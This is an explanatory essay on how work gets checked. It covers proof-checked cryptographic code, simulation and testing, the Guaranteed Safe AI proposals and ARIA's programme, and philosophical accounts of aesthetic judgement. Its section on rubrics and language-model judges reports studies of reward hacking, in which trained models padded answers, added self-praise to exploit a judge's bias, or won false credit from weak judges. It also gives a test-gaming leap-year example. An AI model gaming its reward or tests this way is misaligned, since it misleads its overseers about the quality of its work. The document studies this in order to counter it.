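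The first versions of Fiat Cryptography produced C code and relied on ordinary compilers to translate it into machine instructions. The compiled code ran significantly slower than the best assembly code, in which experts write the individual processor instructions themselves. A bug in the C compiler could also have introduced an error that the proof did not cover.

A later project, CryptOpt, deals with both problems by searching for faster assembly code. It makes small random changes to a program, such as reordering instructions, runs the variants on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. The changes are meant to preserve what the program computes, but the search software might have bugs. A separate checker therefore confirms that the final program computes the same function as the one from Fiat Cryptography. The developers proved this checker correct too, so nobody has to trust the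 search. The guarantee would be the same if a language model suggested the changes.

No program can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. CryptOpt's developers avoided this obstacle by designing the search and the checker together, so that valid results of the search should never fail the check. Their design applies Christiano's policy of asking for work that is easy to check. The method has produced record-speed code for some algorithms on some processors.

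CryptOpt uses a proof to show that a program is correct for every input, assuming the processor works as described, and a measurement to show how fast it runs on the processor tested. Neither covers a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a program can compute the right function and still leak a secret key through tiny differences in its running time, unless a separate rule excludes this.

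### Simulation

Most physical products have no comparable proof, so engineers simulate them. A typical simulator divides a part into thousands of small pieces, calculates the forces between them, moves time forward by a fraction of a second and repeats. A program can then compare the predicted stresses, temperatures or movements with the constraints.

The model does not have to reproduce everything. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending a proposal discussed below, describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The researchers approximated the hardest part to model, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody proved a limit on the approximation's error, so the evidence for it came from real matches.

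Other failures depend on details that a simulator would probably omit. Suppose a robot loads metal parts into a cutting machine, and a jet of coolant washes away the shavings. Someone bumps the hose while inspecting a part. Over the next few hours, shavings build up in the wrong place until the robot can no longer position a part correctly. To predict this, a simulator would have to model how shavings break off, how the coolant carries them, how the cutting edge wears and how often people bump the hose.

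A search through many designs makes even small errors dangerous. Suppose 1,000 candidate beams all have a true stress of 170 MPa, so all of them should fail the 160 MPa limit. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Each beam then has a 2.3% chance of passing by mistake. An engineer who simulates one beam will probably reject it, but an AI system that simulates all 1,000 will find about 23 that appear to pass.

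One defence is to vary uncertain quantities, such as friction, over the range of values they might have in reality and require a design to pass every time. This protects against wrong numbers, but not against an effect that is missing from every version of the simulation, such as the bumped hose.

### Tests

A test uses the product itself, so nobody has to model the steel or the bolts. But it covers only the cases someone tries. If an arithmetic routine fails on one input in 2⁶⁴, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the error, though an attacker who studies the code might work out the input directly.

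*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infers that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. That inference is somewhat generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The conditions may also change. For example, the paper notes that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

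Software tests usually pair inputs with expected outputs. Tests for a function that identifies leap years might be 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). A program that answers yes only for 2000 and 2024 passes all four. An AI model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn tricks like this, which is known as reward hacking. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder to trick this way, because the code has to be correct in all cases.

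The maintainers of a software project decide which contributions to add, and they can reasonably reject code even if it has been proved correct. They might reject a leap-year function that is right for every year because the project already has one, or because the new one is so convoluted that nobody could safely change it later. A program can check for some problems, such as bad formatting, but it is harder to test whether code will be easy to work with in five years. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for whether a contribution is acceptable, and an AI system's test score can overstate how much of its work a project would use.

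### A demand for proofs of safety

Tests seem especially inadequate for AI systems that might be more capable than the people testing them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring proofs instead. A proof checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source, so people could let even a superhuman AI design a machine or write a program, as long as it also supplied a proof that the result meets a specification they control.

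The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose building this requirement into hardware. Processors would run only proof-carrying code, and drones and DNA synthesisers would also need proofs before they could operate. Someone who wanted to use AI to create and spread a virus would then face a separate barrier at each stage. People would generally deploy conventional code rather than neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would translate those methods into conventional code.

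They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They reason that, because computers have only finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. They are right that a proof exists if the property can't fail, but it may be too long for anyone to produce. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw, and if there is one, an attacker may have just as much trouble finding it.

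Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But they also mention that, for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the missiles could not launch without the correct code would have been valid throughout those years.

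Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A checker, which they call a verifier, provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

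A checker's guarantee about an engineering plan may be a proof that failure is impossible or an upper limit on the probability of failure. One scale ranks checkers from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Higher levels use standard tests, then programs that search for inputs that make the system fail. Level 9 gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

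The other two parts are much harder to produce in some of their examples than in others. For a system that translates programs from C into another language, the specification is mainly that the old and new programs do the same thing, and the world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A system for medical diagnosis would need a model of the human body and its environment. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, people would first have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it.

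They support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while less than 0.4% now collapse per decade. They attribute the decline to better engineering theory. Materials and inspections have also improved, so better theory doesn't explain the whole decline. Bridge engineers also achieved it mostly without machine-checkable proofs, by combining calculations with tests and safety margins.

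### The model and the world

The main objection is that such a proof concerns the model, and the model may be wrong. Fetzer made the same point about programs and physical machines. Andrew Dickson raises it against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of his examples, which the essay in reply quotes, is the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing on Mars would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the three-part scheme has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

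Defenders of the proposal accept that the guarantee is about a model. Their first reply is that a model can be correct without being exact, for example if it gives an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature instead of predicting its value. They call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. The beam model, for example, can allow any single load up to 15 kN at any point on the span, instead of exactly 10 kN at the centre. The worst case is 15 kN at the centre, which produces 150 MPa, so the beam passes for every load the model allows.

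Someone still has to know that the load will never exceed 15 kN. Assuming a higher load would be safer, but the same beam fails at 17 kN, and no affordable design would pass under a very cautious model. The model must also include the right kind of load. Checking a wider range of downward forces would not have revealed the sideways sway of the Millennium Bridge.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a checker has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. The system will then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, which is why long guarantees are difficult. Engineers have to estimate ε from data or judgement, and if they underestimate it, the proof will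 still pass the check.

A second reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler, more cautious backup if the measurements depart from what the model predicts. The checker then only has to show that, for the next few moments, the backup could still bring the system to safety, which is easier than showing that an advanced controller will always be safe. This suits a power plant or a slow vehicle. It doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is the accident itself, or if no backup could undo the damage, as with a dangerous molecule that someone has already released.

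In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued in reply to Dickson that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules grounded in physics. He added that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter doubted that the levels of physics connect so neatly, and thought engineers mostly rely on measurements at the level they care about and add large margins to suppress effects they can't model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the basic laws isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

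A third commenter distinguished between protecting a program and protecting everything else from it. One can imagine proving that a program always behaves as specified, even under attack. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the model would have to include every system the program might reach. Omohundro replied to another reader that he was focusing on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which is the easier of the two.

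Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker's model only has to be accurate for the one plan the attacker chooses, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Their remaining, stronger argument is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this and still doubt that the proof is worth the effort when the assumptions are the weakest part.

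### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, its first director, planned work on tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, on specialised AI systems that could use those tools, and on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on applications by April 2025. One aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Researchers already had AI methods for this, but companies had not adopted them because they lacked safety guarantees.

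In November 2025 Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the second kind of work because general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for this work to the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, while letting the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity its main focus.

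Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives a second reason for the change. The original programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs, but timely international consensus on this now seems less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some of the theory projects as closed, others as active, and cybersecurity funding as open on a rolling basis.

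Security software is a sensible place to start, because much of what it interacts with is other software, which people can describe exactly. One precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating-system core. In an American military research programme, it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control depend on.

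ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure to model physical systems, so the change isn't evidence that the critics were right. But it delays the best answer to them, which would be a guarantee about a complicated physical system that holds up in use. Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. She also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

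### Problems with no ultimate test

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that their "wicked" problems can't have a definitive test. They had in mind matters such as crime, poverty and where to build a motorway. They contrasted these with the "tame" problems of scientists and engineers, and listed ten features of wicked problems. Several of these also apply to ordinary engineering, at least in part:

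| Feature of a wicked problem | Does it hold for a beam or a bridge? |
|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | Partly: clients change their requirements, but a contract can fix them |
| It has no stopping rule | Partly: a design can pass every required check and still be open to improvement |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Yes for the whole design, no for a stress limit |
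| There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution | Partly: a load test gives an immediate answer, but not a final one |
| Every attempt counts, with no chance to learn by trial and error | Yes for a large bridge, no for a part that engineers can test to destruction |
| Nobody can list all the possible solutions | Yes for a bridge, no for a beam from a catalogue |
| Every problem is essentially unique | Mostly no: sites differ, but the same formulas apply |
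| Every problem is a symptom of another problem | Seldom in a way that affects the calculations |
| The choice of explanation determines the solution | Mostly no: experiments can often decide between explanations |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Yes: engineers are responsible when people get hurt |

For *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design* (1989), Goel and Pirolli recorded architects, mechanical engineers and designers of teaching materials at work. In all three fields, they say, mistakes in the real world are costly and feedback may take months, so designers test their ideas extensively on models before anyone builds anything. Designers also divide large problems into parts, which Goel and Pirolli call "leaky" because a decision about one affects the others. A program that checks each part separately can therefore approve every part of a design that doesn't work as a whole.

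The ninth feature separates the two kinds of problem more clearly. When the Millennium Bridge swayed, engineers could find the cause by having crowds walk across it. If a city has a high crime rate, one person may blame too few police and another too few jobs. Each explanation leads to a different plan, and nobody can try both plans on the same city from the same starting point.

Rittel and Webber said a plan has no ultimate test because its consequences continue for a long time, and later ones may outweigh the early benefits. A bridge also has lasting consequences, but if it falls, everyone will agree that it failed. Ten years after a new motorway opens, journeys may be shorter, some villages quieter and some shops out of business. People who accept the same measurements may still disagree about whether the city should have built it.

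## Rubrics and language-model judges

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer a language model tries during training. No answer key can supply that score when the task is to give medical advice or explain a field of research, so researchers often use a rubric, a weighted list of separate questions for grading one piece of work.

Teachers graded with rubrics long before anyone used them to grade the output of machines. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, and an analytic rubric produces a grade for each quality, such as clarity or accuracy. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer has some property.

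Suppose the task is to explain why Earth has seasons. People may disagree about how good an explanation is, but they will usually agree about whether it fits each of these descriptions:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Attributes the seasons to the tilt of Earth's axis | 5 |
| Explains that the half tilted towards the Sun gets longer days and more direct light | 3 |
| Claims that summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun | −2 |

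The negative weight marks a fault. A language-model judge, which is a language model that someone has asked to grade work, receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward:

R = (Σ⁺ wₖgₖ + Σ⁻ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no. Σ⁺ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ over those with negative weights. The score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns by having desired properties and avoiding faults. An answer that mentions the tilt, explains nothing further and adds the false claim about summer scores 5/10, or 0.5. Without the false claim, it scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

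An empty page scores 0.2 because it incurs no penalty. Changing the penalty to −10 would lower the first answer's score to 0.28 and raise the empty page's to 0.56. Someone has to choose the weights, just as someone has to when choosing between theories.

### A procedure that can err

A rubric with a language-model judge is machine-checkable in the sense that the whole procedure runs without people. But each yes or no is a judgement by a model, which may misread the answer or lack the relevant facts. A program can test whether an answer has fewer than 200 words by counting them, whereas a judge deciding whether the answer is concise can make a mistake, and a cleverly written answer can mislead it.

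The wording of a criterion affects how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for explanations of why water expands when it freezes. One requires the answer to mention hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to look for it. The other requires the explanation to be scientifically accurate, so the judge has to work out what counts as accurate. Four judges agreed with a fifth more often on criteria of the first kind (an average of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on the second (0.61), although the sample had only 59 of the second kind.

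On 100 judgements that people also labelled, the five judges matched the human label 75% to 86% of the time. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have increased the agreement. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 answers and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13. Replacing one judge with another can therefore make the standard stricter or more lenient.

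A rubric can also combine checks by programs with checks by a language-model judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer without being given the correct time, and a program compares the two. A judge handles criteria that no program can test, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text. Programs handled about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the judge.

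To test this arrangement, Yu and his colleagues wrote 1,000 defective answers. With the program, the system gave false credit to 11.5% of the answers that never stated a final result and to 18.0% of those designed to fool it. Without the program, the figures were 15.1% and 21.2%. On ordinary answers, accuracy was about 95% either way, so testing only those would not have shown the difference.

### Training without an answer key

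Zhang, Feng and their colleagues, most of them at Amazon, found that open-ended questions yield vague rubrics. A request to explain machine learning, for example, has too many good answers for a list of specific criteria to cover, so the criteria become general and judges apply them inconsistently.

Narrowing the question can make this worse. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A model told to make the question more specific rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. The rubric then required the figure 916 ng/dL and an explicit reference to the guideline. The society did publish a testosterone guideline that year, but a model that can't look it up has to guess or refuse. In other cases, the rewritten question referred to a glossary or a complaint email that nobody had supplied.

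All four sampled answers to the testosterone question failed all six criteria. The training method reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so these four provided no training signal. QUBRIC collects points from stronger models' answers and builds a self-contained scenario around one or two of them. In the new version of the question, a sports doctor notices that an Olympic powerlifter has a testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the 13 criteria for this version, such as ruling out natural causes, were met by some answers but not others.

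The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 8,000 such questions. Its score rose from 71.0 to 76.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests for which a language model compares pairs of answers. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Training on scenarios that narrowed the questions without using the collected points raised it to 73.6, about half the gain.

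The same training lowered the score on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow formatting instructions, from 84.0 to 82.3. Another version of the model, trained only on instructions that a program can check, reached 89.4 on IFEval but fell to 63.8 on Arena-Hard. Each kind of training mainly improved what it rewarded. But QUBRIC's average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning also rose, from 56.4 to 62.7. On one of these tests, MuSR, which has exact answers and needs no judge, the score rose from 64.5 to 68.8. The model therefore learned more than how to please judges, although each of the three reasoning results comes from a single run.

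Yu and colleagues report smaller gains for their mixture of programs and judges. They trained models on three datasets and compared the results with training that rewarded only a correct final answer. Averaged over 15 image benchmarks, the mixture scored 77.7 versus 76.4 when trained on the first dataset, 78.1 versus 76.4 on the second, and 78.2 versus 77.4 on the third. They used these same benchmarks to choose the best saved version of every model, which inflates the scores of both methods.

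### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how this applies to rubrics by writing a judge's score as a sum:

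score = true quality + bias + noise

Before training, a judge's score may be a good guide to quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so a judge slightly biased toward length will seldom pick the worse answer. But training reinforces whatever raises the score. A model might gain 0.1 either by learning more medicine or by adding a paragraph of padding, and padding is easier. The score then keeps rising because of the bias, while quality stays level or falls. This is called reward hacking, and it also occurs when a program passes its tests without working.

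Normally nobody can observe the two parts separately, but Wang and his colleagues could because they planted a known bias. One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever the answer had a particular irrelevant feature. They tried each of four features (certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a special format) on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined score rose while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover.

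The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, which also makes the bias harder to notice. On the instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words at step 116 of training and self-praise at step 478. On a medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

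### Errors of the judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI reported experiments with ordinary judges and no planted bias. They distinguished two causes of reward hacking. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies every criterion correctly.

To study the first cause, they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. They did this once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but the training did not use the panel's grades. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from differences in how the judge and the panel applied the criteria.

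Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while the judge's score climbed steeply and the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The pattern with the weak judge also appeared in medical runs using models two and four times as large.

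Panel members can share blind spots, but an outside test supports the finding. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains.

In all, the researchers found 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

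- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out.
- In 29%, the answer was about the right topic but did not make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

The researchers chose these two judges because their accuracy differed. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The gap was smaller on a separate set of answers graded by experts, where the weak judge scored about 75 out of 100 for agreement with the experts and the strong judge scored 80. The panel members scored 79 to 81, about the same as the strong judge, so the panel was not necessarily right when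 the two disagreed.

### Omissions in the rubric

The second cause remained even with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

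The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on truth or things to avoid. Training raised the share of content criteria that the answers satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria on truth or things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. By the end of training, the medical answers were 2.8 times as long as at the start. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one criterion that required advice to see a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by adding the same sentence to every answer. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead, so other rubrics are likely to have the same imbalance.

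Mahmoud and his colleagues acknowledge that these figures show a correlation and don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges without the rubrics also had instructions, which were to score five qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness, and to rate a long answer with errors below a shorter, accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model, and no people compared the two models' answers. Still, most patients would probably agree that a short, accurate answer is better than a long one with errors.

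Replacing the weak judge with the strong one also reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Comparing answers in pairs

One proposed repair is Minsky's comparator, which picks the better of two attempts without giving either an absolute score. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with an adaptive rubric, which a model writes for the particular pair of answers. The model lists how the answers differ, then turns the differences that matter into weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the verdicts are 1, −1 and 2, the weighted average is (3 − 2 + 2)/6, or 0.5 in favour of the first answer. Because judges often favour an answer because of its position, the researchers presented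 every pair in both orders in their benchmark tests and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

On four collections of answer pairs with known preferences, this method picked the preferred answer 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 86.1% when the judge scored each answer separately. When used for training, it led to an average score of 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for separate scoring and 68.4 for a conventional reward model, which learns to produce a single score from examples of human preferences. More than two-thirds of the gain over the conventional model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the new method did slightly worse on another, EQ-Bench.

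In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) combined pairwise comparison with a rubric that grows during training. They had found that when a model trained on a single criterion, its stories improved overall for about 100 steps and then got worse, while still improving on that criterion. So they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. The judge was a frozen copy of the model they were training, so the method didn't need a stronger model.

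Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They did not compare them with stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method is better than a fixed rubric comes from automated judges. The benefit of each part also depended on the subject:

| Training method | Stories: win rate against the original model | HealthBench: improvement |
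|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% | not reported |
| Growing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing pairs made most of the difference for stories, while the growing rubric did for medical advice. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to how definite the criteria are. A judge can decide fairly definitely whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, so a comparison adds little. It is easier to judge whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story.

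### Making the reward harder to game

Another way to repair a rubric is to look for its loopholes before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms that the fault is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

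On nine collections of answer pairs, the resulting rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the method skipped writing out the bad answers, the figure fell to 71.7%. When used in training, the method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But a rubric that survives these attacks may still have loopholes, because the attacker is also a language model and may overlook the same faults as the judge.

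Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential, and an answer that clearly fails one of these gets no reward, however well it does on the rest. If the first criterion about the seasons were essential, an empty page would score 0 instead of 0.2. This rule stops a model from making up for a wrong answer with extra detail, but it doesn't help with a fault that no criterion mentions.

A simpler method is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this with a weaker judge for training and a stronger one for evaluation. With the full rubric, a science model's score from the stronger judge peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. When they dropped about half of the criteria at each step, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were close, at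 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping training at the peak would have gained more than dropping criteria did.

It is hard to know when to stop training, since the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood grows as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four of their main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept rising until training ended, although by then the panel, judging without the rubrics, preferred the original model's answers.

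## Aesthetic judgement and standards that cannot be stated

A rubric for short stories can reward only qualities that someone has put into words. If part of what makes a story good can't be put into words, better weights and better judges won't add it to the score. Philosophers have argued about such standards since the eighteenth century, mostly in discussions of beauty, and researchers have recently tried to measure how much written criteria leave out.

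### Kant and Hume on taste

In 1790 Immanuel Kant argued that people who enjoy Canary wine accept that others may dislike it, but people who call a building beautiful expect others to agree and think that those who don't are missing something. Both judgements express a feeling of pleasure, but only the judgement of beauty claims what Kant called universal validity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), the central problem of aesthetics is how a judgement that rests on a feeling can be correct or incorrect.

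Kant denied that a rule could make a judgement of beauty correct. He imagined a poet who reads to a listener, sees that he dislikes the poem, and defends it by quoting the rules of famous critics. The listener stops his ears and would sooner believe that the rules are wrong than let them decide. A majority can't decide either, since most people can be mistaken about beauty. Kant thought the pleasure of beauty comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, which all people have, so each person may expect it of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this explanation "not particularly plausible", but the problem doesn't depend on it.

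In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of sentiment, but he thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was plainly wrong. For Hume, the standard is the joint verdict of critics who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He illustrated delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

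Hume's standard can be stated, but it describes good critics rather than the qualities that make a work good. Other people can check whether a critic meets some of its conditions, such as practice. Delicacy is harder to check, because most works provide no independent evidence that a critic has perceived them correctly, and if we recognise good critics by the works they admire, the standard becomes circular. Someone building a machine could collect the verdicts of good critics and train a model on them.

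### Sibley's argument

The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave the best-known argument that aesthetic words have no rules in his paper *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). He was interested in words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its ordinary features, which anyone with normal eyes and ears can detect. A vase is delicate because of its thin walls, pale colour and gentle curve, and it can't stop being delicate unless something like this changes.
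2. Many other words have sufficient conditions. Any flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles is a square, whatever else is true of it.
3. No general description of ordinary features is ever sufficient for an aesthetic quality. Regular metre and rhyme may make one poem powerful and another monotonous.
4. Ordinary features can rule a quality out. If a painting consists only of a bar or two of pale blue and pale grey on a fawn background, it can't be garish.
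5. So nobody can establish that something is graceful or delicate merely by applying a rule to its ordinary features.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Sibley also meant to exclude looser rules. For example, there is no fixed list of features that make a person intelligent, but anyone who has enough of the relevant ones is intelligent. Sibley thought that even this kind of rule fails for "delicate", because a vase might have every feature we associate with delicacy and look feeble instead.

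### Testing it on "graceful"

Suppose our first rule for a graceful line is that it bends smoothly and has no corners. A circle passes, and so does a scribble of tight loops. We could also limit how sharply the line bends and require it to curve first one way and then the other. The painter William Hogarth described such a line in *The Analysis of Beauty* (1753). He printed seven wavy lines and chose the fourth as the line of beauty, because the straighter ones looked poor to him and the more curved ones clumsy.

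A program could easily accept lines close to Hogarth's fourth. But a curve that is graceful in the leg of a light chair may look weak under a marble table. We could add a condition about thickness and load, and someone could then look for another exception. Such exceptions make premise 3 plausible but don't prove it, because each one defeats only one rule.

Premise 4 is easier to accept. For example, a line made entirely of short, right-angled zigzags isn't graceful. A program that checked only for features that rule out grace could reject some lines but could never accept one. This is the reverse of McCarthy's weaker kind of test.

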